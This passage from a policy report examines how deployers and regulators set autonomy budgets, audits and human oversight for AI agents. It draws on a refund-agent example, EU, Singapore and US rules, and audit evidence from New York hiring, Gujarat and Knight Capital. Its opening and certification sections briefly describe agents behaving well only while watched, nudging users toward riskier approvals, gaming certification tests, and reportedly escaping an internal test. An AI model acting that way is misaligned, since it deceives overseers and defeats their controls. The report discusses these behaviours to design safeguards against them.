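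Graduated schemes may be especially vulnerable, since they reward good conduct during the trial with more freedom afterwards. Feng and colleagues raise the related possibility that an agent with its own aims could gradually persuade inattentive users to approve riskier actions. They ask how developers could detect this but do not report a case.

The shop can make such behaviour harder by auditing a sample of the refunds that the agent settled alone, chosen only after the money has moved, so that the agent can't tell in advance which refunds someone will check. The manager can compare the fault rate in that sample with the rates under approval and in planted tests. If the agent does much worse when nobody is approving its actions, the shop should discard its whole record. Collecting a new record in the same way would not help, so every action should require approval until someone finds and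 removes the cause.

### Shrinking the budget

An agent's budget may need to shrink even if the agent has not changed. Shajari distinguishes between whether evidence is valid and whether it still applies, using the example of a trading agent that earned its authority in calm markets. After a severe disruption, the earlier tests are still valid, but they did not cover the new conditions. The system could then reduce the size of the agent's trades, require approval, or limit it to recommendations.

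The shop could face the same situation if fraudsters began using a new kind of doctored photo. It should lower the cap at once, but it can keep the agent's record, because the agent hasn't changed. Once the agent can detect the new photos and a fresh sample is clean, the shop can restore the old cap.

When the agent itself seems to get worse, the shop needs a demotion rule that distinguishes a real decline from bad luck. Suppose the manager checks 300 refunds at each audit and recognises every fault in them. The table gives the chance that a single audit would lead to the agent's demotion under two rules.

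| True fault rate | Demote at 4 or more faults | Demote at 7 or more faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7% | Less than 1% |
| 2% | 85% | 39% |
| 5% | Over 99% | 99% |

The stricter rule occasionally demotes a good agent, which leaves staff with more requests to handle for a few days. The looser rule usually leaves an agent with a 2% fault rate in place, so it keeps paying about 40 wrong refunds a day until a later audit. This is a good reason to demote quickly and promote slowly. One fault should be enough to demote an agent if that kind of fault could do severe harm.

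An apparent decline can also have other causes. Weber and Taneja distinguish a decline in the agent itself from a change in the organisation's methods or in the scoring criteria. If the shop extended its return period from 30 days to 60, an agent following the old policy would refuse valid claims, and the shop would need to update its instructions. If the shop changed its definition of a wrong refund, it would have to rescore the old records before comparing them with new ones. If the agent itself had got worse, the shop would restore the previous version and check it more often. The cap can stay low while someone works out which has happened.

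Reviewers can get worse too, which is easy to mistake for improvement in the agent. Weber and Taneja make a falling correction rate one of their conditions for promotion, but they also recommend planted errors because the rate may be falling only because the reviewer has stopped looking closely. If the manager's catch rate fell from 80% to 40%, a sample of 300 with no errors found would bound the agent's error rate at 2.5% instead of 1.25%. The shop should then stop promoting the agent and lower the $50 limit until it has a better auditor.

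A smaller budget must also apply to actions already waiting in a queue. Shajari numbers each state of an agent's authority. In his example, an order receives permission under number 41 and waits. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, and the number becomes 42. Because the order still carries the old number, the gateway refuses it and requires a new decision. Shajari tested the mechanism only with simulated trades, but the shop would need something similar if it held refunds until 5 p.m. and lowered the cap at noon.

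### Certificates from outside bodies

A shop that buys a new agent has no record of its own by which to judge it. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue an autonomy certificate, a digital document stating the highest of their five autonomy levels at which the agent may operate. The certificate would apply to one set of technical specifications, such as the model, instructions and tools, and to one environment.

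The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. An outside body, such as a government institute, non-profit or company, would run private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. A change to the specifications or the environment would require renewal, with a faster procedure for minor updates. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

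Such a certificate sets the user's role but does not cap the possible loss. From a level 4 certificate, the shop would know that the agent asks for approval at certain points, but not whether it judges refunds well or whether $50 is a sensible limit. *Delegation Rights* (2026) recommends certifying each task separately, with stricter standards for actions that are irreversible or financially important. An agent's permission to compare products would then not include permission to pay for them.

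Papakonstantinou and colleagues, writing for the Digital Trust Council, favour certification but describe several difficulties with it. A test captures one moment, while users and their requests keep changing. Feng and colleagues' renewal rule applies when an agent gets a new tool, but it might not apply when a new kind of fraud appears, because the fraud changes neither the agent nor where it works. A system that detects that it is being tested could also earn a certificate it does not deserve.

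Certifiers may come to serve the industry they examine, particularly if developers pay them and can choose among them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose public-interest governance, disclosure of conflicts and regular comparison of different certifiers' decisions. There is little to compare yet, and *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out that certificates from different auditors are not comparable without a standard benchmark. It also finds no formal procedure for renewing certificates periodically, suspending them or withdrawing them in an emergency.

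Another objection is cost, since certification may require measurements that many organisations do not make. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that leading AI companies already keep test results, monitoring logs and incident records, and that a basic certificate could rely on these. This reply is less convincing for a small software company that sells refund agents. Customers could still create demand for certification. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite SOC 2, a voluntary security audit that became practically compulsory for many software vendors because large buyers began to require it.

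The shop could use a certificate to decide which agents to consider and to set a ceiling on their autonomy. It would still start its chosen agent with a small budget and raise that budget based on its own audits. A certificate could be more useful for shrinking budgets, because a certifier that hears about failures from many customers may discover a fault before the shop does. If the shop's gateway checked the certificate each morning, a withdrawal could lower the cap the same day, but certifiers would first need to agree on how to announce withdrawals.

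## What do laws and regulators require?

The shop can choose whether to buy a certified agent. It could probably also run its agent with no daily cap or audit and not break any of the AI rules described below. The European Union requires logs and human oversight for certain high-risk uses, and paying refunds is probably not one of them. Illinois requires annual audits of the largest AI developers. Singapore recommends limits and audits for deployed agents, but a company may ignore the advice. All of this is as of early October 2026.

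### Who comes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to developers, which it calls providers, and to deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act also covers companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU. People who use an AI system only for personal purposes have no duties as deployers.

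The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The duties below would therefore probably not have applied to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

Three articles of the EU AI Act bear directly on oversight: Article 12 on logs, Article 14 on human oversight and Article 26 on deployers. They apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. According to the National Law Review (2026), the first group covers stand-alone systems for uses such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The second covers AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

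A refund agent fits neither description. But an agent that screened 1,000 job applications a month for the same shop would probably count as high-risk.

### Logs, oversight and the deployer's duties

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to build high-risk systems that can record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help people identify risky situations and major changes, and monitor the system in use. The article lists the minimum contents of a log, including who verified each result, only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by features such as their faces. The developer of a hiring agent therefore has to decide whether its log should contain every tool call and the limits in force at the time, which an auditor would want to see.

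IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains that Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee how they work and ensure that deployers use them as intended. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The Act does not specify a number of reviewers for a hiring agent.

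Article 26 tells deployers what to do with the system they receive. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 26*, the shop would have to:

- follow the developer's instructions for the hiring agent
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- monitor the agent, and suspend it and inform the authorities if it seems to present a risk
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
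- tell its employees and the job applicants that it uses the system

Article 26 leaves the shop a lot of freedom in how it meets these duties. Deployers can organise their own staff and resources, and monitoring is tied to the developer's instructions, so vague instructions could lead to loose monitoring. After six months the shop would hold records of about 6,000 applications, but the article doesn't require anyone to check a sample of them. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law.

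### The postponed dates

The European Union's rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law often called the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier. It moved the date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that were slow to set up the bodies that assess AI systems.

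Many agents already in use will stay outside the rules for longer. A hiring agent that the shop starts using in November 2027 will be subject to the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly after the December date. The provision does not specify whether a new version of the underlying model counts as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

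The amendment also strengthened enforcement. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can inspect the premises of companies within its remit, order them to explain their systems and appoint independent auditors to help it. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or worldwide turnover, for example to make the company submit to an inspection. These powers come with no fixed schedule of audits. The amendment includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technologies that assessment bodies can apply to cover, so some of them may specialise in agents.

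### Singapore's advice to deployers

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. MDDI, the ministry responsible, announced the first version in January as guidance for organisations that build or buy agents (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and IMDA updated it on 5 June.

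The framework recommends giving each agent only the tools and data it needs, and having a way to take a faulty agent offline. It recommends limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt. People should approve high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and users may set their own thresholds for approval, such as purchases above a certain amount. If no approver can be reached, the system should refuse the action.

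IMDA doesn't recommend a size for the budget, but one of its case studies describes a limit similar to the shop's daily cap. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks each of the agent's actions against the director's limits, blocks any that exceed them and records the attempt.

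The framework also accepts unattended operation, though someone may audit the agent's actions afterwards.

IMDA recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works. A deployer would track how often approvers reject or change the agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since few rejections or very fast responses may mean they are approving actions without thinking. It would also look for approvers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

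These measures are easy to collect but indirect, because a low rejection rate can also mean that most requests are harmless. Comparing colleagues is more informative if they handle similar requests. If most of the shop's staff refuse 5% of refund requests and one employee refuses none, the manager has a reason to recheck that employee's work. She would still need planted cases to estimate a catch rate.

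### Financial regulators in Singapore and the United States

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) on 3 July 2026. Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS developed it with financial institutions and technology companies for agents that initiate payments, submit trading orders or approve credit. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), SAFR covers what an agent may do, how the system assesses each action before it happens, and which records the institution keeps for later review.

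SAFR relies on automatic checks because agents work too fast for people to intervene. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI* (2026), the checks would keep agents within mandates and risk boundaries the institution sets in advance. An autonomy budget could be one such boundary. But Baker McKenzie notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, so a bank can't be in breach of it.

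MAS also has broader guidelines on AI risk, which urge institutions to match their controls to the risk. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times article by Wei You Pan of the software company MongoDB, supports this approach partly on grounds of cost. Pan cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running a bank's customer-service agent. The figure may not hold for other agents, but it helps explain why banks would want to reserve people for cases such as a suspected fraud or a large transfer to a new recipient.

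In the United States, delegating work to AI does not reduce a company's obligations, according to Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton. They report that the federal banking agencies and FINRA, which oversees US brokers, increasingly expect firms to address unauthorised actions, mishandled data and inadequate supervision. The lawyers suggest meeting these expectations with permissions, approval for some actions, logs and periodic tests of agents that have significant authority. These measures are their advice, not a list of legal requirements.

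### Audits of developers

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) covers frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party every year to check whether they comply with the law and to assess their internal controls. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

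The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Because the developer hires the auditor, the arrangement would score at most 2 for control on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

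Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the comparable laws in California and New York do not require independent audits. It also says that Illinois requires large developers to let employees report concerns anonymously and to give their directors and officers a summary every quarter, which might bring problems to light between audits. At OpenAI, some employees reportedly knew about the German wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it.

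California chose a voluntary approach in two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Senator Jerry McNerney's office, it sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI models and systems. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier version of the bill and called these organisations "effectively super-auditors", because they would judge whether a product does more than the legal minimum. CIO Dive reports that the second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

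The federal government has also relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). It sets no legal penalty for a company that drops its auditor.

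### Why a developer's audit does not cover the shop

An Illinois audit of the developer of the shop agent's model would check compliance with a law on catastrophic risks. The law requires the developer to publish and follow its own protocols (DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor would not examine the shop's gateway, refund log or staff. If an engineer at the shop raised the refund limit from $50 to $500 the day after the audit, the developer would still have passed. Even a month of wrongly paid refunds would be far too small to count as a catastrophe.

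A developer may also have thousands of customers, each with different tools, limits and approvers. One audit of the developer cannot show whether all those arrangements work.

The finance manager's audit has the opposite gap. She could check every refund and still not learn that the developer's staff had ignored an alert about an agent escaping from a test. An audit of the developer's internal controls might reveal that, if it examined controls on such tests.

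An assessment under SB 813 could come closer to evaluating the shop's own agent, because it can cover AI systems as well as models. But the shop would have to request the assessment, which would need to include the cap and the people who supervise the agent.

### Budgets and audits for a single deployment

None of the binding AI rules above requires a deployer to give an agent a numerical budget. Recital 73 of the EU AI Act comes closest. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, it calls for oversight measures that, where appropriate, guarantee built-in constraints that the system cannot override. The shop's cap would fit that description. But a recital explains a law's purpose and does not itself create a duty, and this one gives no number. It also makes the developer responsible for identifying the measures before selling the system, although the deployer is the one who knows how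 much loss it can tolerate.

The EU AI Act does not require a person to audit a particular deployment at regular intervals. The closest requirement applies to police forces that use AI to identify people from recordings. Article 26 requires them to document each use and report annually to market surveillance and data protection authorities. Those authorities can demand the records, but the police write the annual report themselves, and it covers their use of the system, not whether their oversight catches mistakes.

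Older rules for particular industries can be stricter. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders above preset credit or capital thresholds and to review those controls at least once a year. The rule applies whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent places the order, so some AI agents in finance already work under legally required numerical limits.

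None of the new duties on oversight, logs or audits starts before the end of 2026. The AI Act changes due on 2 December 2026 concern sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material and the labelling of AI-generated content.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Limits on the agent | Human oversight | Logs | Audit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Developers of high-risk systems | No | No | Yes, automatic | No | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
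| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers of high-risk systems | No number | Yes, by design | No | No | As for Article 12 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | No number | Yes, by competent people | Keep for at least six months | No | As for Article 12 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Nobody; advises deployers | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended for human oversight | Version 1.5, 20 May 2026 |
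| MAS's SAFR | Nobody; proposal for financial institutions | Proposed | Proposed for some actions | Proposed | Records to support review | 3 July 2026 |
| US financial regulators' expectations | Firms they already regulate | Controls on unauthorised actions | Adequate supervision | Depends on existing rules | Depends on existing rules | Existing duties already apply |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | None for a customer's agent | None for a customer's agent | None for a customer's agent | Yes, of the developer every year | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after qualifying if later |
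| California SB 813 | Nobody; voluntary assessments | No | No | No | Optional | 1 January 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors on the state registry | No | No | No | Standards for auditors | Signed September 2026 |
| White House Accord | Nobody legally; six companies signed | Internal controls at the companies | Board committee | Not specified | External auditor for each company | 29 September 2026 |

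## Do audit requirements keep oversight effective in practice?

A legal duty to audit helps only if someone carries out the audit, the auditor reports truthfully, and the organisation then behaves better. Each step needs its own evidence, because an employer can pay for an audit and never publish it, and an honest auditor can report a fault that nobody fixes.

No published study appears to have measured any of the three for required audits of deployed AI agents. There is little to measure yet, because neither the Illinois audits nor the EU's duties for deployers have begun. The experiments on approving agents' actions test how well people judge requests but don't test whether a legal duty changes what an organisation does. The nearest evidence comes from hiring software in New York, factories in India, a US stockbroker, and people who supervised biased algorithms.

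### A hiring law with few visible audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test those tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Dividing the women's selection rate of 0.4 by the men's 0.5 gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but lets them keep using a tool with a low one.

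For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 students to look for these audits as a job applicant would. The students searched 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The employers were a random sample from a list made up largely of companies that had hired Cornell University graduates. The search found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

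The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have posted the report where the students could not find it. The larger problem is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many others are required to.

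Longer searches found few more audits. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although an industry survey found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap does not show how many companies broke it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found only around 20 employers with published audits and concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer.

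The law's scope matters most for AI agents. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, notes that a company stays outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role in its decisions. If a law on agents had the same test, a company could add a person to approve the agent's decisions and so avoid the audit that would show whether that person catches any mistakes. Suppose a manager at the shop reads the hiring agent's ranking of 1,000 applicants and says she gives it no more weight than their CVs. Only comparing her choices with the ranking could show whether she is right. A legal test based on what the agent's tools can do, such as sending a rejection or moving money, would leave less room for argument about whether the law applies.

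The shop's own expiring budget avoids this weakness because the agent loses most of its allowance if nobody completes an audit. But the shop chose that rule to protect itself, and a company that would rather not know what an audit would find has no reason to adopt it.

### What the published audits reported

Publishing an audit can cost an employer more than withholding it. The fine for breaking Local Law 144 is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A published impact ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. In interviews for a companion study, several audit firms described clients that had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, so applicants never saw the results.

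Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but people in the audit industry told the interviewers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups before the students began their search, and it did not reply when the researchers contacted it. These findings are consistent with selective publication but don't prove it, because that employer may have stopped using the tool.

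Published ratios can also mislead because the auditor lacks data. Gerchick and colleagues found that many audits were missing applicants' demographic details, and that some relied on test data instead of real applications. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84, and also rejects 20 applicants who did not state their sex. The audit would publish only the 0.84, but the true ratio would be 0.70 if all 20 were women and about 1.0 if all were men. After considering the possible effect of the missing details, Gerchick and colleagues conclude that the tools could often violate the four-fifths rule.

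New York City's own checks added little protection. New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the city's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department examined 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same set and found at least 17 potential cases. If all 17 were real and included the one the department found, the department caught about 6% of them.

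Both teams had the same documents, so access cannot explain the difference. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It also relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls about hiring tools that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. A regulator that receives audits of AI agents could fail in the same way, by filing reports that nobody competent reads. It could check for this by mixing reports with known defects into those its reviewers receive, as the shop does with its finance manager.

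The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has also become more aggressive in general under its commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff. The poor results up to mid-2025 may therefore reflect weak enforcement more than the limits of audits themselves.

Nobody knows whether hiring became fairer, because there is no reliable count of the tools in use before or after the law. But Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes employers that stopped using the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. These changes help applicants only if the people who replaced the software are less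 biased than it was, and no law requires employers to publish that comparison.

### When someone else chooses and pays the auditor

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat offers much stronger evidence, because the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the truth. Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different way of organising these audits.

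The existing rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. A plant that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 for a typical textile plant. Many auditors could not have taken all the measurements at the price they charged. The regulator did not believe the reports and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

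The trial covered 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers changed the arrangement in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
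- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of the plants still under the old rules, where the auditors did not know that anyone might check their work. The next table compares the two groups.

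| Result | Old rules (240 plants) | New rules (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that submitted an audit, first year | 74% | 70% |
| Plants that submitted an audit, second year | 64% | 70% |
| Readings reported as legal, compared with the repeat measurements | 29 percentage points too many | About 5 points too many |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
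| Repeat readings for particles that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit for particles, while the engineers found 59% above it. Real emissions vary widely, so a cluster of readings just under the limit suggests that some were made up. Auditors in the new system still reported too many such readings, but they cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants covered by the new rules, so the difference came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

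Plants covered by the new rules also polluted less. Their emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, measured about six months after the last audit visit, and the dirtiest plants improved most. Those plants faced the greatest risk because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large breaches. Honest reports changed plants' behavior in a setting where a bad report could lead to a shutdown. In the year before the trial, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once.

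The trial did not raise the number of audits. About 30% of plants submitted none in a given year, some because they were exempt or had closed, and the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. A reform can therefore make audits more truthful without increasing their number.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial cannot show which mattered most. They argue that each depends on the others. They reason that without repeat measurements an auditor could take the higher fee and still report inaccurately, and that without random assignment auditors known for leniency would still win work. Comparisons outside the randomised design suggest that paying for accuracy helped in its own right.

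Most audits of AI are organised as Gujarat's were before the trial. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that in most outside audits of algorithms, the audited company pays a separate firm to do the work. Developers in Illinois will also hire their own auditors. Illinois has a rule on conflicts of interest, but Gujarat also had safeguards on paper, and those did not prevent false reports. A regulator or an insurer could instead assign the auditor and pay a fixed fee. Repeating a fifth of the work need not cost much. If the shop's auditor checks 652 refunds a week, a second person could recheck 130 of them in about 11 hours.

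Some of the trial will not transfer to agent audits. Legal limits on smoke are numerical, and two engineers with the same instrument should get similar readings. Two honest auditors may disagree about whether a vague request authorised an agent to delete a file, so a gap between their reports would be weaker evidence of lying. But agent audits have the advantage that a second auditor can read exactly the same log, whereas a second engineer cannot measure the same smoke.

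The new payments also worked on auditors who knew how to measure but had a reason not to. They would not help an AI auditor that misses a doctored photo because it has the same blind spot as the agent.

### A required limit that did not stop anything

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a fault in the program that sent its orders to stock exchanges. Knight had a strong incentive to make its controls work, and it was already subject to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) market access rule, which requires preset limits and a yearly review. The SEC's October 2013 order against Knight describes what went wrong.

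A few days earlier, a technician had copied new code to seven of the program's eight servers and missed the eighth, and nobody checked the installation. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old trading function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. When the market opened, the eighth server ran that function on customers' orders. The function was supposed to break a large order into small ones and stop when the large order was filled. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares and had not retested the function, so the server kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, which left Knight holding about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others.

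The account that collected these trades had a limit of $2 million, and the trades reached more than 3,000 times that amount. The limit was part of a system that relied on people to watch the positions and act, and it was not connected to the program that sent the orders. Before the market opened, another system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but Knight had not designed those emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, and this spread the fault to them.

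According to the SEC, when Knight reviewed its controls, it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended, and gave too little attention to what would happen if the order program itself malfunctioned. An earlier mistake with test data had cost Knight about $7.5 million in October 2011, and Knight had fixed that fault without dealing with its wider causes.

Knight's review could fail without anyone lying, unlike in Gujarat. A different auditor on a fixed fee might have produced the same list. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a highly independent but badly designed audit produces only "well-attested irrelevance". Knight's trading loss was 38 times its $12 million SEC fine, so a heavier fine would have given the firm little more reason to be careful.

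This disaster shows that a required limit and a required review guarantee little if nobody tests the connection between them. One case is not enough to conclude that the market access rule failed in general, because the rule had applied for only about a year and nobody reports the losses that a working limit prevents.

An auditor can easily test the shop's daily refund cap by sending a test account one more refund than the cap allows and checking whether the gateway refuses it. She then tries every other tool that can move money. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, so an audit after the losses began would have come too late, and the review's main job was to confirm that the automatic stop worked.

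Knight's fault was easier to contain than some agent failures. Its program rapidly repeated one mistake, so a simple counter could have caught it. An agent can do harm through a few varied and plausible steps that stay under every limit. It may also try another route after a refusal, which Knight's program could not do.

### Can a human overseer make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can itself do harm. He examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. Some forbid fully automated decisions, others require that staff be able to overrule the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human input.

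He argues that policies requiring human oversight assume people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but research suggests that people mostly cannot. The requirement therefore protects the public much less than it seems to. It also makes a flawed system easier to adopt, because officials can answer any objection by pointing to the person in charge of the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on that person instead of on those who chose or built the system.

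Under New York's hiring law, an employer need not have its hiring tool audited if it can show that managers have the predominant role in decisions, whether or not those managers ever correct the tool.

Experiments on biased algorithms give Green's second step some support:

- Green and Yiling Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their release. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm did alone. The scores also pushed their estimates up more for Black defendants than for white ones.
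- Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.
- Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI system. Without a biased recommendation, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases.

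Evidence from real work is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child neglect see a risk score and decide whether to investigate. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) examined four years of these decisions and found that the score alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, which staff reduced to 9%. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a technical fault made the same tool display some wrong scores, and found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones.

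The county's staff had information that the score left out, such as the details of the call, and had worked with the tool long enough to know its limits. Professional experience alone does not explain the difference, since the people in the Joint Research Centre's study were professionals too. Overseers seem most useful when they can check a recommendation against other information, as the finance manager does when she compares a refund with the warehouse's record.

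Two other replies to Green give people a role besides preventing mistakes. A person who rarely changes a decision may still have to explain it to someone it harmed. Wei You Pan similarly accepts in The Business Times that a checkpoint may remain necessary for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene. These are reasons to keep a person, but a company should not then count that person as protection against mistakes.

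The second reply is that Green's remedy has the same weakness as what it replaces. He wants agencies to show in writing that an algorithm suits its purpose, produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit both for public review before using the system. That depends on institutions reading the evidence carefully. New York's enforcement agency had 32 audits to review and missed most of the problems that the Comptroller's staff later found.

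Green's demand for evidence still applies directly to agents. In their paper on how oversight degrades the overseer, Mitchell and colleagues observe that official frameworks describe what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision. Supervising an agent is harder than reading one risk score because the agent may take dozens of steps. In other ways it is easier, because an auditor can find out whether a kettle was returned, while nobody can know on the day a defendant is released whether they will offend.

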